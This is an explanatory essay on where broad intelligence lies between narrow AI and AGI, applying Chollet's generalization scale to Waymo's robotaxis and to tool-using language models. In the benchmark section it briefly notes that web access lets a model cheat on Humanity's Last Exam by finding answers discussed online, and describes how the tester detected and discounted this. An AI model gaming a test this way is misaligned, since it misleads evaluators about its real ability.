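# Broad and general intelligence in AI: how to classify tool-using models and self-driving cars

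## What do narrow, broad and general intelligence mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can handle. Narrow AI is competent only at one task or a small fixed set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) would match people across the range of human cognitive tasks, including new kinds of task, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. Some of the most prominent systems of the 2020s don't fit neatly into either category. Language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, now search the web and write and run software. Self-driving cars carry passengers through city traffic. Both are less specialized than a chess program, but neither can obviously do everything a person can.

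AlphaGo is the usual example of narrow AI. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to play the board game Go, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, but it could do nothing else. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that when the context or specification of a narrow system changes even a little, a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure it to restore its performance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that a narrow game-playing system may need extensive retraining to play on a board of a different size, or to play a second video game with the same logic but different characters.

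This has little to do with how good the system is at its task. In people, skill is decent evidence of general ability. A strong chess player must have learned the game, and could have used the same capacity to learn many other things. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this inference fails for machines, because engineers can give a program skill through hand-coded knowledge or training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores game situations with a good move for each and, in a new situation, plays the move stored for the nearest one. Given unlimited samples, such a table could master any video game without becoming better prepared for the next one.

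### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned of an arms race in self-replicating machines and treated advanced AI as a second route to the same danger. Gubrud used the phrase for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine or planning a battle. His definition did not require the systems to be conscious.

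The term spread by another route. In the early 2000s Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel tells this story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* and dates it to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Goertzel decided against "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", was a rude name for a chess machine like IBM's Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a claim about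 whether machines have minds. Goertzel liked that "general" echoed the general factor in psychologists' theories of intelligence, but conceded that no real system would ever be totally general.

The book's definition requires systems to have some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. Gubrud's definition emphasizes replacing people at work. A machine that engineers had prepared separately for every job in the economy would come close to meeting his definition but would not meet the book's.

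### Steps between narrow and general

Chollet's scale of generalization is the most useful guide to the range between narrow and general intelligence. He informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those already encountered, and he distinguishes four degrees of it.

The scale starts with no generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game plays perfectly, but no position is new to it or its author. Likewise, a proof that a sorting algorithm is correct covers every possible input, so no input is new to the algorithm or its author.

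Local generalization, which Chollet also calls robustness, is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind. For example, an image classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, all 150 pixels square, can sort new photographs from the same sort of collection. Its developers know what kind of picture to expect, though not which one. Machine learning research had focused on this form of generalization from the 1950s up to the time Chollet was writing.

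Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks and environments without further human intervention, including situations the makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's two examples are a "level 5" self-driving car, which can drive wherever and whenever a human could, and a household robot that passes a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which is to walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. It is easy to program a robot to make coffee in one particular kitchen, but in an unknown one it has to find the cups, work out an unfamiliar machine and deal with whatever is on the counter. Chollet likens this degree of generalization to human-level ability in a single broad activity. In 2019 he thought that arguably no existing system had reached it, though researchers were trying with self-driving vehicles, AI assistants and other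 systems.

Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, across any domain within a wide scope. The only examples Chollet could give were humans and possibly other intelligent species. When the scope is the whole range of human experience, he calls it generality, which is what he means by general intelligence. Even human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. People can find a near-shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest route.

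Chollet compares this scale to the structure psychologists have found in human cognitive abilities. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of these abilities, arranges them in three layers. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes a general ability called *g* at the top, about eight broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and working memory in the middle, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. Chollet matches extreme generalization with *g* and broad generalization in one domain with a broad ability. Local generalization and no generalization both correspond to skill at a specific task.

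The match is loose. Working memory is a faculty that people use in nearly everything they do, whereas driving is a field of activity that uses many faculties. Psychologists also dispute whether the top layer, *g*, is real. According to *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, John Horn, one of the theorists the model is named after, considered *g* a statistical abstraction, while John Carroll thought it might have a biological basis but admitted that it might be a mathematical artifact. In humans, *g* reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. We can't assume the same tendency in a machine, which may acquire each of its skills separately.

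### New to whom?

Each level of the scale depends on what counts as a new situation, and a situation can be new to a program but familiar to its developers. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is success in situations the system has not encountered, from developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

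Suppose an engineer studies the puzzles in an IQ test and writes a program that solves them. The program has never processed these puzzles before, so by the system-centric measure it has generalized when it gets them right. The developer-aware measure counts the engineer's knowledge as part of the system. Since the engineer had already seen every puzzle, the score is no evidence of generalization by this measure. The program would have no answer to a type of puzzle the engineer never saw. The only intelligence at work was the engineer's, and Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper of a written proof. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests in much this way.

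Training data can produce the same illusion without any hand-coding. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It played a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. Chollet suggests training on the 16 characters, then introducing new ones that the developers have not seen either and measuring how much practice the system needs to master them. A strong human player can do well with a new character at the first attempt. Chollet applies the same reasoning in defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and in ARC, a set of puzzles he wrote and kept partly private so that nobody could prepare for them.

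Classification should use the developer-aware measure. Broad generalization includes handling situations the developers did not foresee, and a test whose contents they already had cannot measure that ability.

### Competing names for the middle

Other writers have tried to name the region between narrow and general AI, and they don't mean the same thing by it. Sepp Hochreiter (2022), in *Toward a Broad AI*, contrasts "broad AI" with the narrow systems then in use. He starts from a practical complaint: deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, excels on benchmarks and often disappoints in real applications, so that practitioners hesitate to rely on it. A broad AI would considerably surpass narrow AI in four respects:

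- knowledge transfer and interaction
- adaptability and robustness
- abstraction and advanced reasoning
- efficiency, which presumably answers his objection that deep learning is data-hungry

So far this resembles Chollet's flexibility. But Hochreiter also describes a broad AI as a system that "successfully performs any cognitive task" by drawing on its perception, experience and learned skills. Read literally, that description covers far more than driving or housework and is close to what most people would call AGI. A car that drove flawlessly everywhere would fall well short of it.

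In the 2020 paper, Marcus calls his intermediate level "robust artificial intelligence" and defines it mainly by reliability. Such a system need not be superhuman, but people could count on it to apply what it has learned in one context to another, as they would expect of an ordinary adult. Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead counts hyperparameters, which are settings that a person must choose for a system, such as how fast it adjusts during training. His adaptive systems would have none and would still perform competitively across diverse tasks, but he says no such system exists yet. Kriuk grants that large language models cover a wide variety of tasks, including ones they were not explicitly trained for. But he argues that the human has been "moved, not removed", because somebody still has to choose the prompt, the extra training or the documents to retrieve.

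### Applied broad intelligence

"Applied broad intelligence" is not an established term, and it invites a misunderstanding, because "applied AI" is sometimes a synonym for narrow AI, as in the Santa Fe Institute's *Narrow AI & General AI*, a lesson from an online course. In the sense stipulated here, "applied" means only that the ability shows in practical work. Applied broad intelligence is broad generalization, as Chollet defines it, at practical work within a bounded field of activity. A system has it if it passes three tests:

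1. The field of activity is bounded but wide.
2. The system copes with unforeseen situations inside that field.
3. No person has to step in for it to do so.

The game of Go does not meet the width requirement, because its rules determine in advance everything that can happen, even though nobody can list all its positions. Household work does meet it, because no set of rules limits what might be on a kitchen counter. Between those two cases, width is a matter of judgement, and nobody has quantified it.

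Chollet's phrase "without *further* human intervention" allows people to build the system and set it a task, but not to take over partway or reconfigure it because a case turned out to be unusual. A strict enough reading would exclude every system. If choosing a prompt counts as intervention, as Kriuk holds, then so does telling a taxi where to go. Advice that the system requests while it works is a borderline case, and whether it counts depends largely on how often the system needs it.

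General AI is not limited to a field fixed in advance. The system must be able to take up kinds of work that its makers did not anticipate and that it was not prepared for, as a person who can drive may later learn bookkeeping or a trade that did not exist when they were born. Adding fields one by one may not produce this ability. A system prepared for forty kinds of work might pass all three tests in each and still fail at the forty-first. If the list grew to cover all paid work, there would be little reason to withhold the word "general" under Gubrud's definition, but there would still be reason to do so under the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book.

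Anyone using these labels also needs to say what they are classifying. A *model* is the trained neural network alone, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as a learned function from an input context to an output. The *harness* is the software that feeds the model its inputs, runs the tool calls it writes and keeps its records between steps. The *system* is the model together with its harness, instructions, tools and memory. *Harness Engineering* (2026) uses the formula "agent = model + harness", where an agent is a model that can act on the world outside it. These terms are new, and in June 2026 *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) found no reference definition that would settle whether a given piece of software is a harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, since that is what people use, and the three tests likewise apply to whole systems.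 If the labels are applied to components as well, the same machine can get two of them. For example, Kriuk lists the perception software of self-driving cars among narrow systems, while Chollet gives the complete level 5 car as an example of broad generalization. Both can be right, because Kriuk is classifying a component and Chollet is classifying the whole car.

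## Does a self-driving car have broad intelligence?

Chollet gave a car that could drive anywhere a person could as an example of broad generalization. Nobody has built one yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Driverless passenger cars now operate only in certain places and conditions. Waymo is the best available case for the three tests because it is the leading American operator and, unlike its competitors, publishes how many miles its cars drive without anyone at the wheel.

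### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, publishes the standard vocabulary for such limits. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, based on who does each part of the driving. It doesn't count choosing the destination as part of driving.

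| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Coping when the system can't continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system share them | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

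Drivers have to constantly supervise Level 2 features, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which is on sale to the public. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, the person in the car is only a passenger and can sleep. If a Level 4 car can't continue, it has to reach a safe state without help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights.

The last column of the table is what SAE calls the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers designed the system to work. These can include places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives a real example. When Tesla extended the closing time of its robotaxi (driverless taxi) service in Austin from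 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., Elon Musk said the company couldn't go later because it was still working on not running over pets in the dark.

Level 4 and Level 5 differ only in this column. A Level 5 car has no limits of place, time or weather built into its design, though it may stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, as a person would have to. A car that stays inside the United States only for legal reasons could still be Level 5. The difference therefore resembles that between a system that can handle the situations its engineers prepared it for and one that can handle driving in general.

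But the resemblance is not exact, because the levels don't measure ability. Airport shuttles that run on a fixed course behind barriers have been at Level 4 for decades, though their abilities are very narrow. Manufacturers also assign the levels themselves, based on what they designed the system to do. SAE International says no set of tests could verify a level conclusively, and that a Level 5 system wouldn't drop to Level 4 just because it met a road it couldn't drive on. So a car's level can't show that it generalizes broadly.

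### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

The software that drives a car, or driving stack, has to detect and classify what is on the road, prepare a response and carry it out. Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. In outline, a typical stack repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Cameras record colours, signs and lane markings. Lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, and radar measures the distance and speed of moving objects.
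2. The software compares this data with a detailed map made in advance, to work out the car's exact position in its lane.
3. Neural networks combine the sensor data and label what is there, such as a row of cones, a truck with a flashing arrow and two workers.
4. Other networks estimate where each moving object could go in the next few seconds.
5. A planner generates possible paths (stay in the lane, merge left, stop) and scores them for safety, legality and progress.
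6. A controller converts the best path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Some developers now train large networks that do several of these steps at once, so the steps are less separate than they appear in the list. Either way, the map helps a lot while the road matches it. Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that have already been mapped, according to Quartz (2026). At the cones, though, the map still shows an open lane, so the software has to give more weight to what the sensors detect.

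### When the software needs help

If the software can't find an acceptable path, the car can stop and ask a person in an operations centre for help. SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice and the car continues to drive itself. SAE doesn't count remote driving as automation. Its examples of remote assistance are a worker who sends a car a new path around unannounced roadworks, and one who looks through the cameras at an object blocking the lane and tells the car that it's an empty bag.

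Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the staff who assist its cars don't monitor them continuously. They answer specific requests, and the software can use or reject their answers. *Fleet response* (2024), also from Waymo, describes the live three-dimensional view of the scene that staff use to do this. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of these situations before it needs the answer. The company has disclosed one exception to the rule against remote driving. In very limited circumstances, specialist staff can move a car a short distance at very low speed, for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

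Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that Amazon's Zoox works much as Waymo does, while the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide have people drive cars remotely. Two robotaxis that look the same to a passenger could therefore differ in whether they meet the requirement that no person steps in.

### How wide is the field?

By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). City driving easily meets the requirement that the field be wide, since a robotaxi may come across a fireworks crowd, a power cut or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But the field is much smaller than driving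 as a whole. It leaves out unmapped roads, and the cities in Waymo's safety data have no appreciable snow.

Expansion is a test of whether the ability carries over to new places. Waymo publishes its injury crashes per million driverless miles on city streets, up to June 2026, next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
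| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The human rate varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's stays between 0.5 and 0.9. Waymo's rate in Atlanta, the newest of the five cities, is in line with the others, although it is based on only about seven crashes. These figures would be hard to explain if the software had only learned the peculiarities of Phoenix, where the public service began in 2020.

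However, Waymo prepares for each new city. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports plans for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, where human drivers will first map the streets and specialists will run tests. A licensed driver from Phoenix could rent a car in Madrid on the day of arrival and manage, perhaps badly at first. Waymo's results show that its driving skill transfers to a new city after this preparation, but Chollet's Level 5 car would do more. El Español also points out that Waymo still has to prove its record outside the United States.

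### What the crash record measures

Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weighted them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raised the injury figure because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

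An outside study also found that Waymo had a lower crash rate, though by a smaller margin. IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study covers an earlier period and more types of crash than Waymo's analysis, so the results aren't directly comparable.

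This is good evidence that the cars are competent at city driving, but weaker evidence that they cope with the unforeseen. Waymo argues that the two go together. Its cars have accumulated hundreds of human lifetimes of driving on roads and in simulation, so they regularly meet challenging situations, and their crash rate couldn't be so low if they handled them badly. Its examples are a pedestrian who suddenly appears from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. Every developer expects such situations, so by the developer-aware measure, handling them well shows robustness to familiar kinds of event.

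Some of the advantage also comes from software never being drunk, tired or distracted, rather than from flexibility. Waymo's biggest gain in vehicle-to-vehicle crashes was at intersections, where its cars were in 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Constant attention in every direction would account for a lot of that difference. Finally, a crash rate doesn't count mistakes that happen to hurt nobody, such as driving into a closed lane and out again.

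### The closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway driving and recalled all 3,871 vehicles for a software change. According to the recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars failed to recognize the construction zone or the software prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. In terms of the steps above, the error was in labelling the scene, in planning, or in both.

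The cars returned to freeways in July. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, they had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. Around the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol cruisers that were holding back traffic, and officers had to block it with their vehicles. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

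These failures can be read as ordinary errors within the field. Roadworks are foreseeable, and SAE was using them as an example in 2021. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* calls the police manoeuvre on Interstate 280 "a pretty common situation in California". People sometimes drive into closed lanes too, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. Eleven incidents in about six weeks is also a small number for a fleet that drives around 50 million miles a quarter, although only a limited share of those miles is on freeways. If this reading is right, Waymo has a reliability problem that more data and engineering should reduce, and the incidents are weak evidence about flexibility.

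On the other reading, the cars fail in situations their makers didn't prepare them for. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, argues that the technology is weakest when road conditions change. She writes for a climate group that campaigns for public transport and wants tighter limits on robotaxis, but news reports fit her description. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that cars entered flooded streets in Georgia and Texas, passed school buses with their stop arms out, and shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

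A crash on May 8, 2026 may be the most informative case. A Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signaled it to by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. A human driver would have assumed that the instruction still applied, knowing why the officer was there. Floods, cones and hand signals all change what is safe or allowed on a road that otherwise looks normal. These are familiar categories, but the particular arrangement differs every time, and broad generalization includes handling arrangements that nobody prepared for.

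The second reading fits the freeway incidents better, mainly because of their order. Waymo knew about the problem in May, changed the software to fix it, and had the same problem again by October. If the software had represented what a closure is in general, a fix aimed at closures should have worked on later ones too. The change seems to have covered only the kinds of closure Waymo had already studied, though this is an inference, since the company hasn't explained in detail why the fix failed. Even if the incidents were ordinary errors, there is little reason to expect a system that still fails on variations of a known problem to handle unknown ones.

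Waymo's cars are harder to judge on city streets, where they must pass roadworks every day. Neither the company nor its critics have published how often the cars do this correctly, or how often human drivers do. Those two rates would be more useful for classifying the cars than another hundred million miles of crash data.

### Does remote help count as a person stepping in?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly 11,800 staff hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride even without breaks, so the staff can't be driving the cars. But they could still have time to answer a quick question on every trip. Waymo doesn't say how often the cars request help, and the staffing numbers don't show that requests are rare.

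Advice that the car requests, and that its software can reject, shouldn't count as a human stepping in. A person who asks a road worker which way to go is still driving. But the advice does affect who gets credit for the result. When someone tells the car that the object ahead is an empty bag, that person has recognized the bag, just as the engineer in Chollet's example had solved the puzzles. Such cases can't count as evidence that the car copes with unforeseen situations.

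Help on request also has limits when a car, or the public, needs urgent intervention, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) highlighted. The closed lanes show another limit, because software that hasn't recognized a closure won't request help with it.

Other human involvement does count. The officers who boxed in the car on Interstate 280 clearly intervened. So did Waymo's engineers, who had to change the software after it failed to handle closures and hand signals. Such software changes are the kind of further intervention that Chollet's definition rules out. Human drivers need correction too, but they can usually apply it to the next case themselves.

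On freeways, Waymo's cars did not have applied broad intelligence in November 2026. On mapped city streets they come close. City driving is a wide field, the cars make hundreds of thousands of trips a week without a human driver, and their skill has carried over to several American cities. But there is no direct evidence of how they handle situations that Waymo's engineers hadn't thought of, and their trouble with floods, school buses and hand signals on ordinary streets is a reason not to assume that such evidence would be favourable.

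## How do models use tools, and does the added ability count as theirs?

A self-driving car has its sensors and controls built in, but a language model only turns input into output, mostly text. On its own, it can't open a file, look up today's exchange rate or send an email. Tools let it do these things, but they also make it harder to classify, because some of the ability comes from a search engine or a calculator and not from the neural network.

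### One task, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of a shop's sales and asks in which month revenue fell most, in pounds. The harness (the software around the model) puts this request into the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input. It adds short descriptions of the available tools, in this case a web search and a program that runs code. The work might then go like this:

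1. The model writes a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names the code runner and contains a few lines of code to open the file.
2. The harness detects the call, runs the code and adds the output to the context. Here the output is an error message, because some dates in the file have a different format.
3. The model continues from the longer context. The error is now part of its input, so it writes corrected code, and the harness runs that too.
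4. The output shows that the amounts are in euros. The model writes a search call for monthly exchange rates, and the harness returns text from several web pages.
5. The model writes code that converts the amounts and compares the months.
6. With the result in its context, the model writes an answer that contains no call. The harness shows the answer to the user, and the loop ends.

The model only extends a text, and the harness runs any tools by acting on certain parts of that text. The harness can therefore refuse a call, ask the user for permission or stop the loop after a set number of steps. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of the people deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene.

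Ordinary software also looks up exchange rates, but a programmer decides in advance when the lookup happens. In the loop above, the model itself wrote the search call because the spreadsheet turned out to be in euros.

### How tool use became part of reasoning

Developers connected language models to search engines and calculators well before 2025, usually so the model could look something up before it answered. OpenAI took this further with o3, released in April 2025. Like other reasoning models, o3 writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes the sequences of steps that led to good results more likely.

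OpenAI allowed those sequences to include tool calls. Training could then reward a well-timed search, or a few lines of code that checked a guess, without anyone labeling that step as good. As a result, search results can change what the model does next. If two web pages disagree, for example, it may look for the document they both rely on.

Even someone who wants to classify the neural network alone has to give it some credit for tool use. A search engine finds the pages, but the network supplies the skill of deciding when to search, what to search for, and whether to believe the result.

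### Narrow tools and general ones

Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, analysed 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents by February 2026. Stein calls a tool narrow if it gives access to one constrained environment and general if it gives access to an open-ended one. One narrow tool searches for tickets on Ticketmaster, and another sends cryptocurrency through Coinbase. General tools include web browsers, programs that run any code, and tools that control a desktop computer's mouse.

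Narrow and general tools can often do the same job. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a tool made for Google Drive, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right credentials. A system with only narrow tools needs a new one for each new service, while a system with a browser can try to use any website, including those created after it was built. A fixed list of narrow tools therefore limits a system to a fixed set of tasks, which is close to the definition of narrow AI. General tools remove that limit, although the model may still use them badly.

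General tools made up 14.3% of the tools in Stein's data but 45.4% of the downloads. The share of downloads for tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general tools. The download figures cover only about a fifth of the software packages that contain the tools, and they count installations, not how often the tools were used. About 90% of downloads were for software development and other computing work, so the figures mostly show what programmers were trying out. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into narrow and general, and human checkers agreed with it 72% of the time.

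### What tools add to a score

Several developers publish two scores for the same model on the same test, one with tools and one without. They often use *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of about 2,500 very hard questions with definite answers, written by nearly 1,000 experts across dozens of subjects. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions but would not alone suggest AGI.

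The company Vellum reproduces the September 2026 scores of three models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. An earlier pair of scores, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, comes from a summary of Anthropic's own documentation with the same title as the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The AI newsletter thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives November 2026 pairs for two other tests, Chartography, on charts, and BenchCAD, on computer-aided design. The table's last column, calculated from the scores, shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the tools closed.

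| Test | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 10% |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | 89 | 69% |
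| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73 | 92 | 70% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Best earlier Claude model | 49 | 65 | 31% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 75 | 83 | 32% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, tools add only four to eight points. Most of the models' correct answers come from knowledge and reasoning in the network, and a search engine rarely supplies understanding they lack. On Chartography, tools close more than two thirds of the gap, presumably because code can enlarge an image and measure a bar more exactly than the network can. The effect is larger still on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 practical tasks with PDF documents. The same newsletter's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them under the strictest marking, 72.7% with Anthropic's internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools.

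These pairs don't isolate the effect of tools perfectly. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, the harness also condensed the context every 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and let the model continue for up to 3 million, so some of the gain may come from this extra room. Web access also lets a model cheat, because people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss them, had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it on such a site. An appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists the blocked sites. The company evidently doesn't think that everything a system achieves with a tool should count.

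Models can also need fewer tools as they improve. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that gave them extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen. In that game, at least, the extra tools had been making up for a weakness in the earlier models.

### Should the label go to the model or the system?

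Burnell and colleagues also give a practical reason for testing whole systems: developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, and its parts may not be separable. They add that the human brain is also made of connected modules. But they concede that their approach makes the intelligence attributed to a model depend on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. The approach also makes particular abilities harder to test. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its searching. They write that, at the very least, the people whose scores serve as the comparison should have the same tools.

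ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's ARC tests, takes a stricter position. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, its official scores exclude extra harnesses because an AGI shouldn't need outside help to solve new tasks. This exclusion can matter a lot, since Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, with the standard harness and 97.7% with Anthropic's. But even the strict score involves a harness, because any interactive test needs something to pass the model's moves to the task.

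So the contents of the harness matter more than whether there is one. A general-purpose harness such as Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programming, holds no solutions to puzzles its engineers had never seen. If engineers wrote a harness after studying the puzzles, it may contain their insights, like the program in Chollet's IQ-test example, so success with it may not count by the developer-aware measure.

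Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, raise a different objection, which applies even to honest general-purpose tools. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they assess ten abilities separately, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, none of the ten points available for storing new long-term memories. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses a strength to work around such a gap, and they describe two:

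- **Long contexts in place of long-term memory.** Users put an entire body of code or a long history into the context each time. The authors consider this expensive and inefficient, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.
- **Search in place of recall.** A search tool makes up for a model's unreliable access to what it learned in training. It also hides the lack of a memory that records the system's own experiences and updates over time.

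### A person with a notebook

Two bookkeepers both write everything down. One has an ordinary memory and keeps a notebook for convenience, while the other can't form new memories and reads the notebook every morning to find out who the clients are. They might get the same mark on a test taken with their notebooks open, but the difference would be obvious if the notebooks were closed. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that tools can hide a model's missing abilities in the same way. But a client who only wants the accounts done has no reason to close the notebooks, and this is the argument for testing a model together with its tools.

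Over several months the difference would probably show even with the notebooks open. The first bookkeeper would get faster, and might notice that a supplier's invoices looked odd without having written down what normal ones looked like. The second would have only the notes, with more of them to read each morning. If a tool hides a missing ability, a long enough piece of real work should reveal it.

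The evidence from long tasks is mixed. Stein describes research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, that make steady progress on long projects by using several layers of stored memory. This suggests that notes and files can take a system further than Hendrycks and colleagues expected in 2025. But thezvi quotes a report by the testing company Andon Labs that Fable 5.2 "struggles with memory" on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated business for a year.

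Tools should count toward applied broad intelligence, because a tool that is available throughout the work is part of how the system does it. Surveyors can survey even though their instruments do the measuring. A missing ability matters if the work requires it, because the system will then fail at the work.

The objection of Hendrycks and colleagues is stronger for general AI, because a person who learns a new trade acquires skills that can't be written down in a notebook. They object to substitutes that provide only part of an ability, not to add-ons in general. They suggest, for example, that a long-term memory might be a module, such as a small set of extra weights that the system keeps adjusting as it gains experience.

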